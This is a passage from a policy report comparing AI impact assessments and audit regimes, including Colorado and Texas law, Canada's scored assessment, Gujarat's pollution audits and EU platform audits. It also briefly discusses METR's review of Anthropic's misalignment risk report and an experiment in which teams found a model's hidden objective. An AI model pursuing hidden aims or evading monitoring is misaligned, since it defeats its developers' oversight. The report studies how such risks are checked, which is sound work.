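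A company that complied with these duties was presumed to have used reasonable care. The affirmative defense had stricter requirements. The company had to discover a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, cure it, and "otherwise" comply with both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another suitable framework. A company could offer a certificate as evidence that it met the ISO standard. There was no equivalent certificate for the AI RMF, which lets users choose among 72 subcategories, so the company and the attorney general could easily have disagreed about whether the company had complied.

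The attorney general had the power to fill some of these gaps by writing rules on the contents of assessments and the conditions for the defense. Detailed rules could have made the flexible duty more like the regulator's profile described earlier.

### The small part that NIST plays in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which took effect in January 2026, has no equivalent of Colorado's risk programme or annual impact assessment. It mainly bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, is not enough by itself to prove that intent.

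Under the act, a defendant avoids liability if it discovers a violation by following state agencies' guidelines or through feedback, testing or an internal review. The internal review counts only if the defendant "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

Two law firms' advisories to clients, Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA* and Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, describe substantial compliance with the NIST profile as a defense in its own right. The statute's wording doesn't support this reading well. The relevant sentence begins with a defendant who "discovers a violation", and the reference to NIST qualifies one method of discovery. A company that followed the profile perfectly but learned of its violation from the attorney general would have trouble fitting that description. A court may have to settle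 the point.

Even on the generous reading, the clause gives companies little reason to adopt the profile. A company that finds a violation by testing can use the defense without following any framework. The act also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whatever it did. And the defense is of little use to a company like Birch. Its software penalized career breaks, which put older women at a disadvantage, but nobody intended to discriminate, so Birch probably did not violate the act.

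The profile is awkward to use as a test of compliance. It lists 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions, and neither NIST nor the Texas statute specifies how many of these actions a company must take to comply substantially. It also concerns generative AI, whereas software that scores job applicants may not generate anything, so its maker would probably have to rely on another recognised framework.

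Texas may get more information from its investigations. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of the system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, performance metrics, known limitations and monitoring. This is close to Colorado's list, but the company supplies it when asked instead of writing it every year. Companies that expect such a demand have some reason to keep records, but others can wait and write them afterwards. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*, expected the law to subject many businesses to review but few to punishment. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to cure a violation before suing. Penalties for curable violations run from $10,000 to $12,000, so the law would rarely give a company a financial reason to buy a $150,000 audit.

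### What "most recent version" means after a revision

Colorado's act named the "latest version" of the AI RMF, and Texas names the "most recent version" of the generative AI profile. Both phrases seemed simple when NIST had published only one version of each document, but its draft of a version 2.0 makes them harder to apply.

A draft is ordinarily a version, and NIST has published this one. But a court would probably wait for the final text, because a company can't be expected to follow proposals that may change after public comment. The new title is a bigger problem, because Colorado's act quoted the name "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework", while the draft is for an "SI Risk Management Framework". A company that preferred the old text could argue that version 1.0 was the latest document with the name in the statute. A regulator could reply that NIST calls the draft the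 successor. The regulator's argument seems better, because the legislature plainly wanted the reference to keep up with NIST.

The Texas law poses a further difficulty because it cites a profile of the framework rather than the framework itself. NIST wrote the profile in 2024 to accompany version 1.0, and the profile's suggested actions follow that version's numbering. If NIST finishes version 2.0 before updating the profile, the "most recent" profile will refer to an outdated framework, and Texas companies might still have to follow that profile to use the internal-review defense.

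Neither statute set a transition period. Suppose NIST publishes a final text the day before a company discovers a violation. Under a literal reading of either statute, the company doesn't comply with the latest version, even if it followed the previous one for years. A court would probably look for a way to avoid this result, but the company can't be sure of that when it decides how much to spend on its programme.

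Older statutes handle revisions to frameworks better. Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law gives companies one year from a revised framework's publication date to adapt. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), drafted for the act that replaced the state's 2024 act, avoid the problem by citing a specific version of an accessibility standard, "version 2.2 of December 12, 2024".

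An open-ended reference can also raise a constitutional question, because courts in some states doubt that a legislature may adopt standards that another body has yet to write. That body would in effect be making the state's law. The objection is stronger where the law requires following the framework than where following it only supports a defense.

### Colorado's reversal

Colorado replaced its 2024 act before the main duties took effect, so they were never tested in practice. They had been delayed until June 30, 2026. In March a state working group proposed a much narrower law built around notice and transparency. Legislators introduced a bill on May 1 and the Senate passed it six days later, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing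 Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concerns about over-regulation, which it says also led to the federal campaign against state AI laws and Europe's decision to delay its own.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on January 1, 2027. It does not require impact assessments or risk management programmes, and it does not mention NIST or ISO. It also drops the earlier law's general duty of reasonable care, presumption and affirmative defense. Under the new act, compliance is no defense to a violation of any other law.

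| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk programme | Required, and judged partly against the AI RMF or a similar framework | None |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after substantial changes | None |
| Developer's documents | Included how it evaluated the system for discrimination | Intended uses, training data, known limitations and instructions |
| After an unfavourable decision | Reasons, correction of data and an appeal | An explanation within 30 days, correction of data and human review if commercially reasonable |
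| Company's protection | Presumption and affirmative defense | 60 days to cure most violations, until 2030 |

The replacement relies on individuals instead of assessments. An applicant rejected by Alder's software will learn that the employer used it and can ask for a person to reconsider. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than defaulting to the software's output. Under the draft rules, the employer must also give specific main reasons, so citing "internal standards" is not enough. The applicant might learn that a career break counted against her, which she could not have learned from a published ratio.

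But she won't learn that the software selects older women at 0.63 times the rate for men, because she sees only her own case. The 2024 act required employers to look for such patterns, whereas under the new one somebody would have to gather many individual explanations and notice what they had in common. The two approaches would work better together, since assessments can reveal patterns and explanations can show how they arise.

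The rules could restore some pressure to test. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asks whether developers should have to disclose any testing, with its methods and results, or else state that they did none. This requirement would cost little to enforce. Alder could still decide not to test for age, but its customers might hesitate to buy software from a company that admitted it had not tested.

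The notice also offers two definitions of the systems the act covers, and the choice between them resembles the problem in New York. Under the first, an output falls outside the act only if its effect on the decision was trivial. Under the second, it may fall outside if other factors played a significantly larger role. An employer that gave a score 30 percent of the weight would be unlikely to avoid the act under the first definition, but under the second it could argue that the other factors, with 70 percent of the weight, played a significantly larger role. The benefits software might be exempt under either definition, because the act excludes some activities related to fraud prevention.

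The attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, 2027, and took comments until October 26, 2026. Even then, he can't enforce the new act immediately. A magistrate judge granted a request from xAI and the state to pause the lawsuit, in an order that covers both the 2024 act and its replacement (US District Court for the District of Colorado, *Minute Order*, 2026). xAI has 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general can't investigate or punish anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was still on hold.

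The court has not ruled on whether the 2024 act was lawful, and nobody enforced it long enough to learn whether it worked. A broad process duty can lose political support before it produces any results, as this one did. Business groups had objected to the cost of the assessments, and the people the assessments might have protected had no experience with them to cite in the act's defense.

### Canada's scored assessment

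Canada has much more experience with a mandatory assessment, though only within government. The Treasury Board's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support decisions about people. The assessment is an online questionnaire. Recent versions have more than 60 questions about risk, on subjects such as the people affected and the source of the data, and roughly 40 about what the department has done to reduce that risk.

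The questionnaire turns the answers into a percentage, which places the system at one of four levels. The level then determines the department's duties.

| Level | Score | Expected effect of decisions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Brief and reversible | The software may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Short-term and probably reversible | The software may decide alone, after expert review of the system |
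| III | 51–75% | Lasting and hard to reverse | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Permanent | A person must make the final decision, and the Treasury Board must approve the system |

Unlike the AI RMF, this design doesn't let a department set its own risk tolerance and then declare the system acceptable, because the score triggers fixed duties for training, notice, explanation and human involvement. A reviewer can check whether the department carried them out.

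The department fills in the questionnaire itself, however, and has a reason to seek a low score. If it earns at least 80 percent of the available points for mitigation, the tool deducts 15 percent from its risk score. Suppose the city's benefits software were a federal system with a raw score of 55 percent. With enough point-earning answers about consultation, testing and record-keeping, it would drop from Level III to Level II, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision. That is reasonable if the measures reduce the risk. But many questions cover only whether a measure exists, and, as Selbst's criticism of the yes-or-no format suggests, a department can truthfully report a consultation that changed nothing.

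The level reflects the expected importance of the decisions more than the quality of the software. Two programs that decide the same kind of claim could have the same score even if one made twice as many errors. The assessment is more useful for deciding which systems to examine more closely than for showing that any of them is safe.

Departments must publish their assessments. In 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden of Western University compiled a register of about 300 automated tools that Canadian public bodies had used or tried, nearly all of them federal. The government had published fewer than 20 assessments at the time. This gap does not prove that departments broke the rule, because some of the tools made no decisions about people, some were experiments, and some predated the directive. As in New York, outsiders couldn't easily tell which assessments were missing.

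The Treasury Board has reviewed the directive several times and changed it in response. Amendments in 2023 extended it to the government's internal services, such as hiring, and required departments to publish at least a summary of the expert reviews before using a system. These changes are useful, since the original rule let a department keep a critical review to itself. But in its own reviews, the Treasury Board mainly examined the rule and how departments applied it. It did not compare errors or complaints in assessed systems with those in unassessed ones, so we can't tell from the Canadian record how much harm the assessments prevented.

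### Minimum practices for US federal agencies

US federal agencies have come closest to working under a mandatory version of the AI RMF. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the President's policies, to set minimum practices derived partly from NIST's framework. OMB's March 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, applied these practices to AI that could affect people's safety or rights. By December 1, 2024, an agency had to complete an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, have someone outside the development team evaluate it, and monitor it in use. If the system affected people's rights, the agency also had to look for discrimination, consult the people affected and give them a way to appeal.

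Unlike the AI RMF, the memorandum had a sanction. An agency that didn't comply in time had to stop using the system, unless it obtained an extension of up to a year or its chief AI officer waived a required practice. To grant a waiver, the officer had to find in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

The government's 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses of AI. Agencies classed a few hundred of them as affecting safety or rights and received extensions for 206. An agency might have sought an extension because it needed time to do the work properly or because it had put the work off. The extensions do show that an eight-month deadline was too short for many systems already in use, even with the threat of having to shut them down.

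In April 2025, President Trump's administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which kept much of the structure. The practices now apply to "high-impact" AI, and agencies had until April 2026 to adopt them. Agencies must still test systems before use, write impact assessments, monitor results, train staff, provide human oversight and offer appeals. The new memorandum dropped the separate duty to identify and reduce algorithmic discrimination. It kept waivers and requires agencies to publish summaries of them. Two administrations with very different views on AI regulation have both required impact assessments, which suggests that officials consider them workable but is weaker evidence that they improve decisions.

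Earlier experience gives reason to doubt that agencies always do what such documents require. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho examined how agencies had carried out two earlier executive orders and a statute on AI. Using public records, they could confirm compliance with fewer than 40 percent of the requirements, though agencies may have met others without disclosing it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that only five of 20 agencies had given complete information for every use in the AI inventories they had to publish.

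A company that a regulator can fine might do better than an agency that answers to the budget office, or it might do worse, because publishing an unflattering assessment could lose it sales. The federal figures are most informative about the preliminary steps. An organisation has to know which systems it has before it can assess them, and many large organisations have struggled with that.

### Factories that had to plan

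The strongest evidence that a planning duty can change results comes from pollution control. During the 1990s, 14 US states made factories study their use of toxic chemicals, look for ways to reduce it and write a plan. Factories generally did not have to carry out the plans or cut pollution to a particular level. Scholars call this management-based regulation, and Colorado's 2024 act would have been an example.

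Lori Bennear tested the effect of state planning laws in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). She used data that just over 31,000 manufacturing plants had reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of the chemicals that factories release. Because states adopted the laws at different times and many never did, she could compare changes in releases at plants with and without a planning duty. This comparison is more reliable than looking only at regulated plants before and after a law, since pollution was falling almost everywhere. Releases fell by roughly 30 percent more at the plants that had to plan, and those plants were more likely to adopt measures that prevented pollution at its source. The effect faded after about six years.

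This is a large effect for a rule that set no limits. The plans may have worked by drawing managers' attention to savings they had missed, since a factory that wastes less solvent also buys less. The easy savings would run out after a few years, which would explain why the effect faded. The benefit of AI assessments could fade in a similar way if the first one catches obvious faults and later ones mostly repeat it.

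Reported releases are an imperfect measure of pollution because a plant must report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount in a year. If its use falls just below that amount, its reported releases drop to zero, even though it may still release almost as much as before. In a later paper on Massachusetts, one of the states with a planning law, Bennear estimated that such cases could account for as much as 40 percent of the apparent decline in releases. Plants also calculate their own figures. The planning laws probably reduced pollution, but the size of the reduction is less certain.

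Three features of the factory laws may not apply to AI. Toxic releases are measured in pounds, but there is no agreed unit for harm from hiring software. Neighbours and journalists could look up a plant's figures every year, so they could eventually see if a plan had achieved nothing. Reducing waste also often saved a factory money, whereas removing the penalty for career breaks might save Alder nothing. Bennear's study therefore supports an AI planning duty mainly where the organisation also has to publish a measure of results. For the benefits software, the city could report each year how many honest claimants it investigated and how many lost payments.

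Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), identify a difficulty with using this approach for AI. It appeals to governments when companies differ too much for one technical rule and regulators can't easily measure the results. But regulators who can't easily measure results also can't easily tell whether a company's plan is any good. This was less of a problem for the factory laws because a separate law had already created the register.

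### Ohio's cybersecurity defense

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is the closest precedent for rewarding companies that follow a NIST framework. When customers sue a company for negligent security after criminals steal their data, the company has an affirmative defense if its written cybersecurity programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is similar in structure to the AI RMF, and more detailed sets of controls. The programme must suit the company's size, the sensitivity of its data and its resources.

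The law requires nothing of companies that don't want the defense, and it expressly does not set a minimum standard. Several other states, including Utah and Connecticut, have passed their own versions. This shows that the approach is politically attractive, since it offers businesses protection instead of a penalty.

Researchers have yet to show that Ohio's data security law reduced breaches. Comparing breach reports in Ohio and neighbouring states would be a natural test, but the results would be hard to interpret. Companies with better security also detect more breaches, so a successful law could raise the number of reports at first. Large companies operate in many states and may have adopted a framework for other reasons, such as a customer's contract. Courts have also done little to define the law's phrase "reasonably conforms", because data breach lawsuits often settle before a judge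 has to interpret it.

A defense of this kind would probably improve companies' practices less in AI than in cybersecurity. A company that loses its customers' data also faces repairs, lost business and embarrassment, so the defense adds to incentives it already has. When hiring software wrongly rejects an older applicant, she bears nearly all of the loss. She may never find out that the software harmed her, in which case she won't sue, and the defense is valuable only to a company that expects to be sued.

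The Ohio law also protects a company that did everything required on paper and still lost the data. That may be fair in cybersecurity, where a skilled criminal can defeat good precautions, but with AI the fault usually lies in a product that the company built or bought and could have tested. Colorado's 2024 version was better suited to AI because a company had to find and cure the violation as well as follow a framework. A stronger version could also require the company to produce its test results and the limits it set beforehand. Birch could then qualify after fixing its software, while Alder's memo would not be enough.

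## Whether it matters more who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

New York City lets employers choose and pay their auditors, and Colorado's 2024 act would have let companies assess themselves. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient with the client, however good the standard is. Economists have tested how much this matters, but in audits of factories rather than software.

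### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the plant and the state regulator.

The system already had much of what people now propose for AI audits. It had numerical limits on pollution, and audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all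 the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. They picked about half at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
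2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

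The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, without the auditors knowing they might. The comparison showed that 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below it.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report compliance falsely, which implies a false-report rate of about 6 percent. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. This difference is modest compared with how much plants differ from one another. The dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely, made the largest cuts.

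Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in 2010. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more truthfully under the new rules. Its certification was the same in both cases, so a lack of qualifications can't explain the false reports. Accrediting AI auditors might therefore achieve little if clients can still replace them for being strict.

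### Why no single change gets the credit

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depended on one another. A higher fee alone would not stop a plant from paying the auditor extra for a good report. Repeat readings would have less effect if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency, and random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the work. Some non-randomised evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus further improved reporting in the second year.

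The argument is convincing, but the experiment didn't test it. Testing every combination of four changes could take 16 groups, with only about 30 plants in each. A legislature that created a central fund but left out the repeat readings would be trying something untested, so it could not count on an 80 percent drop in false reports.

A regulator that can punish careless auditors as well as their clients may need fewer repeat checks than the earlier illustration suggested, because an auditor who carries out many audits is more likely to be checked than a client who buys one. Suppose the regulator repeats a random 20 percent of AI audits. A company that buys one audit a year has an 80 percent chance of not having it repeated, but an auditor who carries out ten has only an 11 percent chance (0.8 to the power of ten) that none of them is repeated.

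### What AI audits lack

The engineers in Gujarat could repeat a reading because everyone measured the same pollutants, at the same places, with the same equipment. A few parts of an AI audit can be repeated in the same way. Anyone with the data can recalculate a selection rate, and a repeat check would quickly have exposed the New York auditor who scored applicants with a random-number function.

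A repeat check would not have exposed Alder, because a second auditor using the same records would get the same overall ratio for women and still learn nothing about older women. Repeating an audit shows whether its results are correct, but the second auditor will miss the same harms if the standard doesn't require anyone to look for them.

Gujarat's plants also had legal limits to meet, which is why they wanted false readings. If an AI law has no pass mark, a company doesn't need its auditor to lie. It can publish a bad ratio and keep using the system, or hire an honest auditor who doesn't investigate much. Independent auditors would still help, because they would have less reason to keep the audit's scope narrow, but the Gujarat result is weak evidence of how much.

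The new rules also did not lead more plants to take part. In each year, between a quarter and just over a third of the plants in each group filed no audit, some because they thought the requirement didn't apply to them. New York City has a similar problem with employers, and changing who pays the auditor would not solve it.

### Detailed standards and deficient financial audits

Supporters of testable criteria take financial auditing as their model. US companies still pay for their own audits, but since 2002 listed companies have had to let a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, hire the auditor. Financial auditing therefore shows how much standards and inspection can achieve when the client pays the auditor.

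The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a selection of audits every year. Its most serious category of findings, Part I.A, mainly covers audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The accounts may still be right, as the board cautions in its report on KPMG (PCAOB, 2026). The table shows the share of inspected audits in this category at the Big Four, the largest accounting firms. The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters and the latest from Flook (2026).

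| Year of inspection | Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

In 2025 the rate was 5 percent at Deloitte and at EY, 9 percent at PwC and 13 percent at KPMG. Smaller firms did much worse, with 34 percent at BDO and 33 percent at Grant Thornton. The rate for audits of brokerage firms was 66 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The board picks many audits because they look risky, so these rates don't describe the typical audit. The rates still show that a detailed standard doesn't guarantee that auditors will follow it.

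The standard does let inspectors prove that an auditor fell short, because they can identify evidence the auditor should have gathered but didn't.

There is also evidence that inspection improves audits. Some countries refused to let the board inspect their auditors, even those whose clients sold shares in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux, in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment would provide. But clients paid the auditors in both groups, which suggests that inspection can help even without changing who pays.

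The recent improvement is harder to interpret. PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 18 of 64 EY audits one year and three of 64 the next, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance alone would produce the Big Four's fall in deficiencies from 2024 to 2025. It does not determine whether audits, inspection methods or the regulator's attitude changed.

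The PCAOB credited its own efforts for the improvement in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reported that in 2025 the board's chair was forced out, its disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37, and its financial penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million. Fewer deficiencies could mean that auditors improved or that inspectors became more lenient. An AI inspectorate would face the same doubt unless it published enough detail for others to check its work.

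### The audits of large online platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates auditors' independence more closely than New York City does. Very large platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether they meet their obligations under the act, including those on recommender systems, advertising and risks to society. They still choose and pay the auditor, but the auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result, sell them other services related to what it audits in the year before or after the audit, or audit them for more than ten years in a row.

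In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), Terzis, Veale and Gaumann predicted that traditional audit firms would take much of the work, and warned that these firms could standardise it in ways that weakened the law. They also warned that subcontracting and tight deadlines could dilute more ambitious methods from research. Traditional firms did take much of the work, with EY, Deloitte and KPMG carrying out most of the early audits. The DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, says in *DSA Audits* that these firms have mainly audited companies' finances and sustainability claims, which doesn't necessarily prepare them to judge how a platform works.

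Nineteen providers published their first audit reports under the Digital Services Act at the end of 2024. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) describes how the act left many terms undefined and the reports disclosed benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. Deloitte, which audits platforms under the act, found that platforms had interpreted terms differently, so some benchmarks varied significantly. A platform with an easy benchmark could therefore get the same audit opinion as one with a demanding benchmark. An average of 109 obligations per platform also fell outside the scope of the audit.

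Under the rules on influencers, for example, a platform must give users a way to declare that a post is advertising. Auditors interpreted this obligation differently and tested it with different levels of rigour, but every platform passed. A reader who compared only the auditors' opinions would conclude that all the platforms did equally well.

The auditors did find faults. KPMG (2026), another of the auditors, compared the opinions on individual obligations in the first two rounds:

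| Opinion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that 18 of the 19 platforms received an adverse or qualified overall opinion in the first round of audits. A platform with such an opinion may still have met most of its obligations. But the results show that auditors paid by platforms were willing to criticise them in public, which counts against the simplest version of the argument that paying for an audit buys a clean report.

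The rise in positive opinions could mean that platforms fixed the faults, that auditors became more lenient, or that platforms chose benchmarks they could meet. No independent team repeated a random sample of the tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, so we can't tell from the published opinions which explanation is right. Solarova and Pecher (2026) studied how the reports treated minors, recommender systems and targeted advertising, and wrote in January that little was known about how well the audits ensured compliance.

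The social network X's change of auditor looks suspicious. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions even in areas that the European Commission was investigating, including X's management of risks to society. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that the large accounting firms were trying to establish a different norm for areas under investigation. X had a different auditor the next year. Of the 19 providers with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. X may have had other reasons, and one case proves nothing about the market as a whole. But other auditors can see what happened to FTI, and a rule against fees that depend on the result doesn't protect an auditor from losing the next contract.

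### What METR could see at Anthropic

Auditors of the most capable AI models have even less to measure against. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports on whether its AI could cause a catastrophe. One section of its August 2026 report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed that section in October.

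In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited abilities, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

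The reviewers had seen Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However, the reviewers relied entirely on the internal report, so they could not look for problems that its authors had missed or left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

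METR later got much deeper access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors. METR could examine more than before, but readers had to take more of its reasoning on trust. METR reduced this problem by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

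Nobody had defined how much evidence would be enough to rule out misalignment, so the October verdict can't be turned into a pass or a fail. Anthropic and METR could agree that the risk was low and still disagree about whether the report had shown it. The question about AI that automates AI research was more definite, because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A regulator could act on a finding like that if the law attached a consequence to the threshold. Currently, Anthropic sets the threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) includes an update to it.

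People also disagree about whether METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, noting that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access and that METR discloses its staff's strong social ties to people at AI companies. These are reasons for caution, though METR's published criticisms show that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes.

Accenture, a consultancy that will also evaluate Anthropic's models, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and says they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.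 Under the definitions used earlier, Accenture is therefore a second-party auditor. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. Pooled funding would resemble the central fund in Gujarat.

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks it is premature to talk about verifying companies' claims because the claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that this would let other scientists judge which evaluators were competent and make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. Publication would provide some of the same check on evaluators as the repeat readings in Gujarat, but only to the extent that companies allow it. The redactions in November show how much companies can withhold.

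### How strong the evidence is for each safeguard

Independence has several parts, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Someone else assigns and pays the auditor, and engineers repeat some of the work | One randomised experiment, which tested the changes together and only for pollution |
| A public body inspects auditors | Lamoreaux's comparison of foreign auditors, but an unclear recent trend in the United States |
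| Auditors need certification and can't keep a client indefinitely | Gujarat had both, and 29 percent of audits in the comparison group still contained a false report of compliance |
| Auditors see confidential information | METR's October review, and a small experiment in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective |
| Auditors own no shares in the client and take no fee that depends on the result | Mostly argument, though the conflict of interest is obvious |

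Certifying auditors, like accrediting certifiers under ISO/IEC 42006, could still keep out incompetent auditors. But Gujarat shows that certified auditors will file false reports if their clients reward them for it. There is therefore better support for the proposal in *Outsider Oversight* to let a regulator choose auditors, or a central fund pay them, than for relying on certification alone.

The reform in Gujarat doesn't show that who hires the auditor matters more than the standard, because it worked in a system that already had legal limits, an agreed way to measure pollution and a regulator willing to punish plants. Without those, an independent auditor can still report honestly, as METR did, but nobody has to act on the report.

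New York City would be a good place to test the idea on AI, because its law already prescribes a calculation that a second auditor can repeat. The city would first need a register of employers that use hiring software. It could then assign and pay auditors for a random half of them, let the others hire their own, and repeat a fifth of the audits in each group.

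## What a sound assessment contains

Even an auditor the city assigns and pays needs something definite to examine. A sound assessment provides this in eleven steps, from deciding which systems to assess to publishing the results. Suppose the city's benefits software now flags suspicious claims instead of ranking them, and that 200 of the city's 10,000 claimants (2 percent) are committing fraud.

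### Two methods to build on

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, describe an audit that a company's own staff carry out before launch. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. The audit has five stages, each of which leaves documents behind:

- Scoping: auditors review what the system is for, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
- Mapping: they record who builds the system, interview them, and start a list of the ways it could fail. Safety engineers call this list a failure modes and effects analysis.
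- Artifact collection: they gather the engineers' documents, including a "model card" on how the model performs for different groups and a "datasheet" on where the data came from. If a document is missing, someone has to write it.
- Testing: they try to make the system fail, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
- Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles, agree on repairs with the engineers, and file everything in a design history, as makers of medical devices do.

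NIST received the paper by Raji and colleagues in August 2021, while it was collecting information for the AI RMF.

Cathy O'Neil's memo *Auditing as policy* (2023), written for a meeting of the OECD's competition committee, begins with the question "for whom does this fail?" An auditor lists the people with a stake in the system and how it might harm each of them, chooses a way to measure each harm, and sets rules for reporting the results. O'Neil compares the measurements to the dials in a cockpit. Because a plane and a train need different dials, she thinks regulation can't describe an accountable algorithm in much detail but can require the process of choosing the dials.

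| Step | NIST function | Stage of the internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger and scope | Govern, Map | Scoping, but no trigger |
| 2. Purpose and alternatives | Map | Scoping |
| 3. People affected | Map | Scoping, mapping |
| 4. Possible harms | Map | Scoping, mapping |
| 5. Pass marks | Govern, Map | Left open |
| 6. Tests | Measure | Artifact collection, testing |
| 7. Decision | Manage | Reflection |
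| 8. Remedies and appeal | Manage | Repairs, but no appeal |
| 9. Monitoring | Measure, Manage | Brief mention |
| 10. Independent review | Measure | None |
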